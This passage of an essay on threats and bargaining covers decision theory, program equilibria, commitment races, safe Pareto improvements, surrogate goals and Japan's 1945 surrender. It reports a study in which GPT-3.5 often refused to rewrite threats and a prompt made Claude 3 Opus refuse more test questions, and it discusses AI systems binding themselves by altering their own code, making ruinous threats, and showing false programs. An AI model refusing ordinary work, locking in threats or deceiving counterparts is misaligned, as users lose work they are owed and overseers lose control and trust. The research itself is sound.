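Mark Vorobej objected that W's best disposition changes from retaliating to yielding once S attacks, so an agent that chooses the best disposition should then choose again. Gauthier could answer that W does better as the kind of agent that never chooses again, since otherwise nobody would fear its threats. But once S has attacked, being that kind of agent no longer helps W either.

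MacIntosh's own solution is to let W's preferences change. If, judged by its present preferences, W would be better off with different ones, it is rational for W to acquire them. W would then value revenge at more than 10 points, which would make resisting rational in the ordinary sense.

Lewis agreed with Gauthier that W should form the intention to retaliate, but denied that W should act on it. Gauthier thought this inconsistent. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. But he also noticed that W cannot have a real intention unless something in it would move it to act. If this is a desire to retaliate, retaliating satisfies a desire W has. Lewis thought this made the act rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would conflict with nearly everything else W wanted.

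### Gauthier's change of mind

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his earlier view and held that it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves one better off than if one had never made it. Promises can pass this test. For example, a farmer whose crops ripen first gains by promising to help a neighbor harvest later in return for help now, and is still better off after keeping the promise.

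Carrying out a failed threat normally doesn't pass this test, because it leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never formed the intention to retaliate. W ends up with −10 if it retaliates and would have had 0 without the intention. Retaliating is therefore irrational by this test, and because W knows this in advance, it can't sincerely make the threat.

Gauthier made an exception for policies. Suppose W has a policy of resisting, and five earlier opponents have each conceded 15 points because of it. If a sixth attacks and W loses 10 points by resisting, W is still 65 points ahead, so carrying out the threat is rational. A policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one so disastrous for its maker to carry out that the harm would outweigh everything the policy could gain. He also suggested that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people,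 because the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) considered what such a policy would mean for the target. He imagined people who can't hide their dispositions from one another. One is a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that would destroy the desert island where he lives with one other person, and he makes that person his slave by threatening to explode it.

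The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in. A threat-fulfiller gains nothing by threatening someone he knows will ignore him, and he would then have to blow himself up. Parfit agrees that making this change is rational. But suppose the threat-fulfiller forgets this for a moment and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses and both die. Parfit considers this refusal irrational, even though it was rational to acquire the disposition that produced it.

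Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, used the same story against another of Gauthier's revisions, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it has made one's life go better overall. Suppose ignoring threats once saved this person's life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has made the person's life go better overall, yet it would be absurd to die over a coconut with freedom a few minutes away. This also counts against Gauthier's exception for policies. A W that has collected 75 points from earlier opponents keeps them whether or not it resists the sixth, so those points give it no reason to lose another 10.

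Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be useful at the moment of acting. That would deal with the coconut example, but by the time a promise falls due, the person keeping it often has nothing more to gain from being trustworthy. Gauthier would then lose his argument for keeping promises, which was mainly what he wanted to defend.

Parfit also imagined taking a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber sees no point in threatening him. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug is rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts is rational too.

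I find Parfit's distinction convincing as an account of the word "rational", but S can't rely on it for safety.

If W has really become disposed to resist, it will resist, whether or not philosophers call the act rational. Parfit and the early Gauthier also agree on which disposition W should acquire if it can.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theorists reject the paradox's first step, that W should reconsider after the attack by comparing only what can still happen. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) recommends choosing the policy that does best overall and following it whatever the agent then observes. A policy specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. Theories of this kind are called "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before updating its beliefs on what it sees. Wei Dai proposed the best-known version,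 updateless decision theory, in 2009.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), leads to similar advice for a different reason. An agent's decision procedure works like a mathematical function, and anyone who predicts the agent accurately must in effect compute the same function. The agent should therefore choose as if its choice determined both its own act and the prediction.

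In one of their examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, and she can't stop the program herself. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts it only if she expects payment. A victim who considers only what happens after the program starts will pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A victim who follows functional decision theory refuses, and so never receives the demand.

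Whether refusing is better than paying depends heavily on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will pay. Suppose she mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. The refuser then loses 1,000,000e dollars on average, while a payer whom she always blackmails loses $1,000. Refusing is better only if e is below one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a letter that resembles blackmail but contains no real threat. A house may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. An owner who treats acts as evidence will pay, because paying would be a sign that the house is sound, but paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If one house in ten has them, owners who would pay lose $100,900 on average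 and owners who would refuse lose $100,000.

Policy choice can also favour making threats. If S can predict W well enough, a W that follows functional decision theory resists after an attack, because S would attack far more often if W were disposed to yield. This matches Gauthier's early conclusion, and Parfit's objection applies here too, since the attack has already happened by the time W resists.

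Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge decision theories by how much their followers tend to gain. Parfit would answer that people can benefit from being irrational. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only those in pink bow ties act rationally, the belief would be useful but false. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why the theory has had difficulty gaining acceptance in academic philosophy and why he thinks it is wrong. The outcome of a standoff, however, depends less on which theory is correct than on which one the parties follow and whether they can recognise it in each other.

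### Refusing some of the time

A party that always refuses unfair demands loses everything whenever the other side makes one. Yudkowsky described a milder rule in a work of fiction. One person proposes how to split 12 units with another, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. If the fair split is 6:6 and the proposer asks for 7, the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then gets slightly less than 7 × 6/7, or 6 units, on average, which is worse than asking for the fair share.

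| Proposer asks for | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 6 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 75% | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 67% | 6 | 2 |
| 11 | 55% | 6 | 0.5 |

The averages in the table are upper limits, which the players approach as the probability approaches the stated figure. A responder who rejected every unfair offer would get nothing in any of these rows. The milder rule also does less harm when two people honestly disagree about what is fair, since the responder rejects a 7:5 offer only about one time in seven.

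The rule fails if the proposer can make another offer after a rejection. Suppose the proposer first asks for 11 units, then 10, and so on down to 6, and the responder applies the rule to each offer separately. The proposer then gets about 10.3 units on average, and the responder only 1.7. The responder can prevent this by refusing all further offers after one rejection, even fair ones. But a proposer sometimes improves an offer for an innocent reason, such as learning that the goods are worth more than expected. The responder can't always tell this from a tactic, and would lose a good agreement by refusing.

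The rule also works in the standoff, where a fight takes the place of no deal. Suppose W can do 30 points of damage and considers Nash's division fair, with 90 for S and 10 for W. If S demands everything, W should yield with a probability just under two thirds. S then expects just under 100 × 2/3 + 70 × 1/3, or 90 points, which is no more than it would get by offering W 10. If S demands 95, W can accept with a probability just under 0.8.

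If W can do 120 points of damage and regards keeping the whole good as fair, it can yield at most one time in six without giving S something to gain by attacking, so the rule is hardly milder than always resisting. If W can do 1,000 points, it can yield nine times in ten. The rule therefore avoids the most damage when the damage W can do is large compared with what S wants.

To work out these probabilities, W needs to know what S would lose in a fight. W must also really be prepared to resist when chance requires it.

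### The symmetry objection

The argument for refusing threats assumes that the threatener responds to the target's policy. The blackmailer gives up because she sees that her victim would refuse. But she could adopt a policy of starting the program whatever the victim would do, and a victim who sees this and responds to it will pay. A threatener can therefore gain the same advantage by ignoring refusals as a target gains by ignoring threats.

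Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, criticises the view that advanced AI systems will avoid conflict because they reason well about such games. He thinks smart agents probably will avoid catastrophic conflict, but he doesn't find the usual arguments for this compelling. In the standoff, S can adopt a policy of attacking even if W will resist, and W can adopt a policy of resisting even if S will attack anyway. Each policy works against an opponent that adapts to it. If both sides adopt these policies, they fight, so choosing policies rather than acts doesn't settle which side should yield.

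Defenders of refusal reply that W should look at why S is unresponsive. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder that rolled down a hill by itself, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall. But someone who pushes a boulder because he expects drivers to swerve would have no reason to push it if drivers were known not to swerve. On this view, W should give way to natural dangers but not to an S that made itself unresponsive to win concessions.

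This is a good reason for W to refuse, but S can use the same reasoning. S can decide to disregard W's unresponsiveness if W adopted it to prevent attacks, because giving way would encourage more Ws to do the same. Each side also needs to know how the other came to be as it is, and each has a reason to conceal its own history.

A better reply is that the two positions may not be equally strong. Each potential victim who refuses makes threats against the others less profitable. A threatener also takes a large risk if carrying out the threat would hurt it badly. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9 percent sure of payment. But a threatener with many victims may gain enough from the others to make carrying out one threat worthwhile. The case for expecting refusal to prevail is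 therefore strongest when the demand is small, carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener, and neither side will face many others like its opponent.

One side would also break the symmetry by adopting a visible policy first, but this gives both sides a reason to hurry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that incompatible commitments by different actors could produce such a "commitment race".

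### What counts as a threat

A rule of never giving in to threats needs a baseline of conduct for judging what counts as a threat. S in effect tells W to hand over the good or face an attack, and W tells S to stay away or suffer damage. If each counts only the other's ultimatum as a threat, both can refuse on principle, and they fight.

Parfit calls a declared intention a warning if carrying it out would be worse only for the other side, and a threat if it would be worse for both. A landlord who will evict a tenant for not paying, and let the flat to someone else, is giving a warning, which the tenant would be foolish to ignore. By this test, W's retaliation is a threat because it loses W 10 points. Whether S's attack is a warning or a threat depends on what W would do. If W can do 120 points of damage, S gains by attacking only if W yields, so W's policy determines which one it faces. If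 W can do only 30 points of damage, S gains by attacking whether or not W yields, so W faces a warning, and a rule against giving in to threats doesn't help it.

A party can also evade the test by delegating. W's vengeful officer would be glad to set off the explosives, so the same words from him count only as a warning. One can prevent this evasion by asking whether anyone appointed the officer, or changed his preferences, to win a concession. The baseline then becomes what would have happened if nobody had tried to influence the other side, which is much harder to establish.

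Gauthier counts an act as a threat if it would be inappropriate on prudential, moral or legal grounds, although he discusses only the prudential ones. Legal or moral grounds could favour W, since taking someone's property is wrong and defending it usually isn't. But they help W only if S accepts that W owns the good. W's retaliation may also be wrong if it would kill innocent people, as in Kavka's example.

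Another possible starting point is the existing situation, which makes the threatener whoever first proposes to make the other worse off. In one of Gauthier's stories, two farmers maintain a lane together. One plans to stop, knowing that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The other threatens to let it fall into ruin. The first farmer is the threatener if the starting point is their existing cooperation, but if it is a situation in which neither owes the other anything, he is only declining to work and his neighbour is making the threat. The choice of starting point matters just as much if W seized the good from S a year ago.

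| Baseline | S's attack, if W can do 120 points of damage | W's retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own interest | A threat only if W would resist | A threat |
| Law or morality | A threat if W is entitled to the good | Legitimate defence, unless it is wrong for another reason |
| The existing situation | A threat | A response to a threat |
| A fair division | A threat if it would leave W with less than its fair share | A threat if W uses it to demand more than its fair share |

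The probabilistic rule uses a fair division as its baseline, so nobody has to decide who threatened first. The two sides can still disagree about what is fair. With 120 points of damage, W might claim the whole good because W already holds it, while S might point to Nash's solution, which gives W only 55.

Such a disagreement needn't always lead to a fight. Suppose W can do 30 points of damage and thinks it should get 10, while S sincerely thinks W should get 5 and offers that. If W always refused, the two would lose 40 points between them. Under the probabilistic rule, W refuses slightly more than one time in five, so their average combined loss is about 8 points.

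## Agents that can verify each other's commitments

W's sensor deters S only if S sees it and believes that W can't disconnect it. Human commitments often don't meet these conditions, because nobody can observe an officer's intentions directly or prove that a contract has no secret exit. Software agents may be able to meet them more easily. If a program determines what an agent does, the other side can read the program to find out how the agent would respond to an attack.

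### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other players' programs before acting. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models in games of this kind, uses the usual payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the ordinary one-shot game, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.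 If both players submit it, both get 3. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1.

The same trick works for S and W. Suppose both submit a program with these instructions:

- If the other program is identical to this one, S takes 85 points and leaves W 15, and nobody fights.
- If it is different, S attacks (in S's copy) or W resists any attack (in W's copy).

S could get at most 70 by submitting something else, and W could get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Like the sensor, the program leaves W no choice after an attack, but it can also make W's resistance depend on what S has committed to.

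Now suppose S submits a version that gives S 90 points and W 10, while W submits one that gives S 80 and W 20. Each program detects that the texts differ, so S attacks and W resists, which leaves S with 70 points and W with −10. Either would have done better by submitting the other's version, so this pair is not an equilibrium. But if they choose at the same time, neither knows which version the other will submit.

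A stray space in one of the texts would have the same result. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. The difficulty is making sure that two programs running each other eventually finish.

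### Many possible bargains

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how much conditional commitments can achieve. In game theory, a folk theorem is a result showing that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium, originally in repeated games. Here, two players choose from a set of commitment devices, each of which selects an action in response to the other player's device. For any finite two-player game, there is a set of devices whose equilibria include every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player no less than the lowest payoff the other player could hold it to. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can play the original game instead.

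A commitment device must respond to the other party's device, not to the other party's final action. Kalai and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

Their theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's because it allows joint lotteries. Suppose the good is a throne, and S and W agree that W should keep it with 15 percent probability. Each submits a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more, and let W keep the throne if the result is below 0.15. Neither side can bias this lottery as long as the other picks its number at random, so they don't need a trusted umpire. If the devices also bind S to the result, they remove the objection that S would ignore a lottery it had lost.

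If W can do 30 points of damage, it can hold S down to 70, and S can hold W down to 0. Every division that leaves W with between 0 and 30 points is therefore an equilibrium for suitable devices. If W can do 120 points of damage, it can hold S down to 0, and every division of the good is an equilibrium, including the one in which S takes everything. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) adds that every Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise remains an equilibrium of the program game, because each player can submit a program that plays its part regardless of the other player's program. "S attacks and W yields" therefore remains an equilibrium even when W could have bound itself to resist.

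Verification thus makes W's threat credible but doesn't settle what W gets for it. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale takes place only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the parties will usually settle on a contract through ordinary conversation. Talking may not help S and W much, because they want different contracts and each has a reason to insist that it will sign only its own favourite.

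When players have private information, *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) further limits the possible outcomes to those in which no player gains by misreporting what it knows. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes devices that can also disclose private information on agreed conditions. W could use one to show S its explosives only after S's program was committed to not removing them. This would overcome one of Fearon's obstacles to peace, that W cannot prove its strength without losing it.

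### Committing before the other side does

If W can do 30 points of damage and S reads W's program before choosing its own, W can get 29 points by committing to resist unless it receives them. But if S has already committed to a program that attacks unless W accepts a single point, and W reads that program before choosing its own, W's best reply is to accept, which leaves it with 28 points fewer.

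Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this gives agents a strong reason to commit as early as possible. He had in mind agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. He called them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and also cowards, because they give in to anyone who is credibly committed, however that commitment came about.

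An agent can win the race to commit even if it commits later than its opponent, provided the opponent predicts that commitment before making its own. Learning about the other side is therefore dangerous, because an agent can yield only to a commitment it knows about. But if S and W each commit without knowing of the other's commitment, they fight.

This can happen even between agents with good intentions. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Years later they meet and go to war. In the 100-point example, Nash's solution gives W 10 points. Compared with a fight, S could gain at most 30 points and W at most 40 (if W has nothing to hand over besides the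 good). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side four sevenths of its maximum gain, which leaves W with about 12.9 points. If S insists on Nash's solution and W on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they fight over a difference of about 2.9 points and destroy 40.

Kokotajlo argues that capable agents may rush to commit even if they see this coming. In his view, both would benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing before it has finished thinking, so the commitments may date from a time when the agents were less wise. He answers the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats by saying that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code. He wasn't certain that the problem is large, and nobody has observed such a race between capable AI systems with much at stake.

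The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes a case in its April 2026 research agenda where two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Neither can verify the other's demand until later. To try to avoid this clash, each could have made a conditional commitment to withdraw its demand if the other's turned out to be incompatible. But each may fear that the other would exploit such a commitment by demanding more, and so prefer an unconditional demand.

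### Bargaining in two phases

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) builds the race into a more general model. The bargaining phase starts at a time T, when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. The programs then output their demands and what they will do if the demands clash. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise each agent does what its program specifies, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

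Most of the interesting decisions come before T. An agent can bind itself to limits on the program it will eventually use, such as never accepting less than 10 points. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. It can also use the time to think through more strategies or develop better ways to commit.

A program can adjust its demand to its opponent instead of fixing it in advance. W's program might demand 30 points if it can prove that S's program would concede them, and otherwise accept any offer of at least 10. It would therefore still settle with an S that refused to go above 15.

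Suppose W wants to use this program but cannot yet make it credible. Before then, S could commit to an offer of 1 point, expecting W to learn of it and accept. W can make that pointless by blocking incoming information until its own program is ready. But S can do the same, and if both do, they may commit to incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so a program that insists on 90 points for S can meet one that insists on 20 for W. Both folk theorems describe programs that are best replies to each other, which means each side must in effect have guessed correctly what the other would submit. Dropping that assumption seems right for a standoff that happens only once, since the two sides have no earlier rounds to correct their guesses from. DiGiovanni also does not require the agents to maximise expected utility, commit simultaneously or share a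 decision theory, and counts a resolution to choose by policy as one more commitment.

Without further assumptions about what agents believe, the model can't predict how often they will fight. DiGiovanni also simplifies by assuming that all commitments are fully credible, that nobody has private information of the kind Fearon described, and that only two agents interact at a time, which leaves out reputation.

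### Honouring a threat without executing it

A failed bargain destroys 40 of the 100 points that S and W could have shared. They may be able to save those points even if they can't agree on a division or predict how they will bargain.

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) shows how this can work when the parties bargain through representatives. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would have used. In the paper's example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. If both send armies to claim it, each gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries leave the decision to expert commissions and don't know what the commissions will do.

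But the countries can agree to change the instructions. Each tells its commission to raise no army and to send at most an unarmed leader to claim the desert. It also tells the commission to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions now face a game with the same structure and rewards as before, so they should play it the same way. Wherever there would have been a war, two leaders make rival claims, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives a matching one, because otherwise a country that kept its army could invade.

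Oesterheld and Conitzer need to assume that the representatives never choose an option if another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are fairly weak, and neither requires predicting who will give in.

S and W can do something similar. They send delegates to negotiate, and agree that if the delegates fail to settle, S will take 90 points and leave W 10 without a fight. But they reward the delegates as if there had been a fight, with 70 for S's delegate and −10 for W's, so the delegates have the same reasons to make or refuse concessions as before. If the delegates settle, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the agreement. If they fail, S and W are each 20 points better off than if they had fought.

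The delegates' rewards are essential because they determine whether asking for more is worth the risk. Suppose W can be sure of 10 points by asking for 10, or can ask for 25 and risk failure. If W gets −10 points for failing, asking for 25 is worthwhile only if the chance that S agrees is greater than 4/7. If W gets 10 points even when it fails, it loses nothing by asking for 25.

### When each side has a reason to agree

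The same temptation can arise when the parties choose their delegates. If W knows that failure will be harmless, it may appoint a more stubborn delegate. S's delegate might then concede 25 points instead of 10, leaving S 15 points worse off than without the arrangement. Each side therefore has its own reason to take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other to raise its demands.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition. In the weaker one, an agent must make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. In the stronger one, its demands must also not depend on whether it expected the other side to take part. An agent that chose a high demand long ago because it expected a safe Pareto improvement to protect it could still meet the weaker condition.

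S and W also have to choose among many possible improvements. After a failed negotiation, they could leave W with anything from −10 to 30 points, and each wants most of the 40 points saved. If they can't agree on the split, they fight after all. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial solution through renegotiation, in which the programs make their original demands and, if those clash, look for an outcome that both prefer to a fight. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which agents individually prefer to use such programs, and no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. W would then get at least 0 instead of −10, even if S insisted on everything. S might gain nothing, since conceding W's largest possible demand of 30 would leave it with the same 70 points it gets from a fight.

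If S and W bargain in person, they can't set anyone's rewards. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers players who replace the real game with a harmless copy and commit to act on the result. The copy's payoffs must be a rescaled version of the original ones, so that the players have no reason to play it differently. S and W gain nothing from this, even if they can pay each other. Settlements of 80 to 20 and 90 to 10 both use all 100 points, so neither can improve for one side without hurting the other. The rescaling must therefore leave 80 and 90 unchanged for S, which means it also leaves 70 unchanged.

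Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. S and W sell a security that pays its holder 40 points if their negotiation ends in what would have been a fight. In that case they make payments instead of fighting, which leaves S with 70 points, W with −10 and the holder with 40. If the buyer thinks the chance of a fight is one in ten, the security is worth 4 points, so S and W get 2 each from the sale whatever happens. Since every outcome improves by the same amount, neither side has a reason to bargain differently. The scheme requires that the buyer can't influence the talks, that S and W make no earlier commitments that would raise the price, and that the price stays secret until the talks are over, because S and W might otherwise learn from it how likely the buyer thought a fight was.

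### Surrogate goals

One side can sometimes make such a change by itself. Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 that the target of a threat could adopt a surrogate goal, an additional goal that draws threats away from what the target really values. In the standoff, S is the target of W's threat to do 30 points of damage. Suppose W owns a worthless old ship, and S instructs its agent to treat the ship's sinking as a loss of 30 points. If W would lose 10 points by resisting but only 9 by sinking the ship, it will threaten to sink the ship instead. S's agent gives in as often as before. If it refuses and W carries out the threat, S ends up with 100 points instead of 70, and W with −9 instead of −10.

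W loses no bargaining power, so it has no reason to object. But it must believe that S's agent would concede as much to save the ship as to avoid the real damage. The ship must also be slightly easier to threaten, or W would have no reason to stop threatening the real damage.

In its 2019 research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation pointed out that an agent may adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and so on. If each goal is slightly easier to threaten than the last, threats become steadily more attractive, and the agent may concede much more than it would with a single surrogate goal.

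Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If S adopts the goal first, it will really care about the ship when it decides how stubborn its agent should be. If S fixes its demands first, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns, it may do so knowing that it has no stake in the coming threats, and W would be right to distrust it. AI developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, they might strictly forbid a system to change its goals without human approval, and a conflict might then leave no human able to approve the change.

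### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiments on the idea. It uses 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in equally often to both threats.

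They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then had it respond to the rewritten version. Each step used a fresh context, so the model did not know in the last step that the threat was harmless.
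- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and recorded how often the model gave in. Their main measure was the average squared difference between the model's responses to ordinary threats before the change and to surrogate threats afterwards. Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. This ranking held for all the models. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

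A surrogate goal should affect only how the model responds to threats. An agent that always protected money from burning might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. With the three-step procedure, the models' behaviour changed by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model. The change was a little over 5 percent with the simple prompt, about 9 percent with fine-tuning, and more than 10 percent with the simple prompt when the model could not reason in writing first. The simple prompt also sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more of the questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores.

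Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it has the fewest side effects. It is also easy to see why it works, since the model's final decision is about an ordinary threat. But the experiment tested only the target's side. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. If the target could also run advertisements to counter the rumours, for example, it would be unclear which response to burning money matched that option.

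The models' ordinary responses to threats also depended partly on the prompts. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions to prevent this. The models were at least two years old when the paper appeared, and newer ones might do better with a simple prompt.

### False programs and one-sided verification

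Nearly all these results assume that the program an agent shows is the one that controls it. The Effective Altruism Foundation illustrates the problem with two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but neither can verify that this code controls which button the other presses. If W would yield whenever its program was false, S should accept the settlement of 85 to 15 only if it thinks the program is more than 50 percent likely to be genuine. S's program may be false too, and if W's program lets S's forces in because the texts match, S gains 15 points by taking everything.

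It isn't clear how much a commitment helps when the other side can't see it. Kalai and colleagues cite one analysis in which hidden instructions to an agent can't really change the equilibrium of a game, and another in which they can change the payoffs drastically. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify only after the event. Later verification is easier to arrange, but discovering a broken commitment helps only if the injured side can still impose a penalty.

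Reading an agent's code may also not reveal its goals, because a system that has learned its behaviour from data may not have them written anywhere in its program as readable instructions. The Effective Altruism Foundation expects that such systems will have to signal their goals through their actions, which is slower and makes deception easier. It suggests that cryptography might help an agent prove that it has a surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to a particular threat.

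Verification may also work in only one direction, if a more capable S can analyse W's program completely but W can make little sense of S's. W's threat can still work, because it depends on S understanding W's program. S also gains nothing by committing first if W can't read the commitment. W could lock in a demand for 29 points, and S would do best to accept it, unless S had already bound itself to offer less. But W couldn't use a program that settles only with a matching copy, because it couldn't tell whether S's copy was genuine. W also couldn't verify a promise about what S will do once W has given up its explosives.

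## Surrender on terms and the winner's promise

A party that can do only 30 points of damage can't keep a good worth 100 to its opponent, so at best it can give up the good on terms. Paul Kecskemeti, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made the classic study of such bargains in *Strategic Surrender* (1958), which compares how France, Italy, Germany and Japan gave up in the Second World War. Amrine (1958), in a review with the same title, quotes his definition of a surrender, in which winner and loser "agree to dispense with a last round of fighting".

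A beaten side still has residual capacity, which is the harm it can still do. The winner would have to suffer this harm to finish the war by force, so it may offer the loser terms in exchange for not inflicting it. Kecskemeti thought winners easily overlook this because they assume a beaten enemy has no strength worth considering. In his account, France kept partial sovereignty by surrendering in 1940, and Germany avoided long final operations. *Concluding a War*, another review of the book, objects that the French capitulation was in effect a total defeat, and that only the later Allied victory saved France from the consequences.

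The loser's government also has the authority to order its forces to stop. This was one of Kecskemeti's reasons for criticising the Allied demand for unconditional surrender. If the winner refuses to deal with the enemy's government and waits for it to fall, there may be nobody left who can surrender. According to *How Do Wars End*, by the French military research institute IRSEM, Roosevelt and Churchill adopted the demand in January 1943 for the sake of the alliance. They wanted to placate Stalin, who was pressing them to open a second front in Europe that year.

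### Japan in 1945

By June 1945 Japan's leaders had reduced their war aims to defending the home islands and preserving the "national polity", which centred on the imperial system. Shoji's *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War* describes a split over how to do this. The foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, wanted to negotiate before the Americans invaded, while the army wanted to strike them one heavy blow before negotiating. The army's plan, Ketsu Go, was to win better terms by inflicting heavy American losses, and it is a main subject of Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*.

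The Americans had good reason to fear the landing. An estimated 35 percent of the forces they committed on Iwo Jima and Okinawa had been killed or wounded. They planned to land fourteen divisions on the southern island of Kyushu in November and expected to face six Japanese divisions there. By August their codebreakers had found fourteen Japanese divisions on the island. Japan also had about 10,700 aircraft, many of them for suicide attacks, while the planners had expected 3,000 at most. General MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the attackers might soon have no advantage in numbers, which was "not the recipe for victory". And if Japan never surrendered as a state, the Americans would have to defeat four to five million men under arms across Asia and the Pacific.

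Resistance would have been far worse for Japan. About half its people lived in areas that couldn't feed themselves, and the blockade had already stopped most shipping. On 11 August the American air force made railways its priority. Frank estimates that a few days of railway bombing could have put nearly half the population in danger of starving.

On 26 July the Allies had issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces but didn't mention the emperor. On 9 August, after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms on the single condition that the imperial institution survive. The army minister and the chiefs of staff wanted three more conditions: Japan would disarm its own forces, it would try its own war criminals, and the Allies would not occupy the country. The emperor sided with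 Togo.

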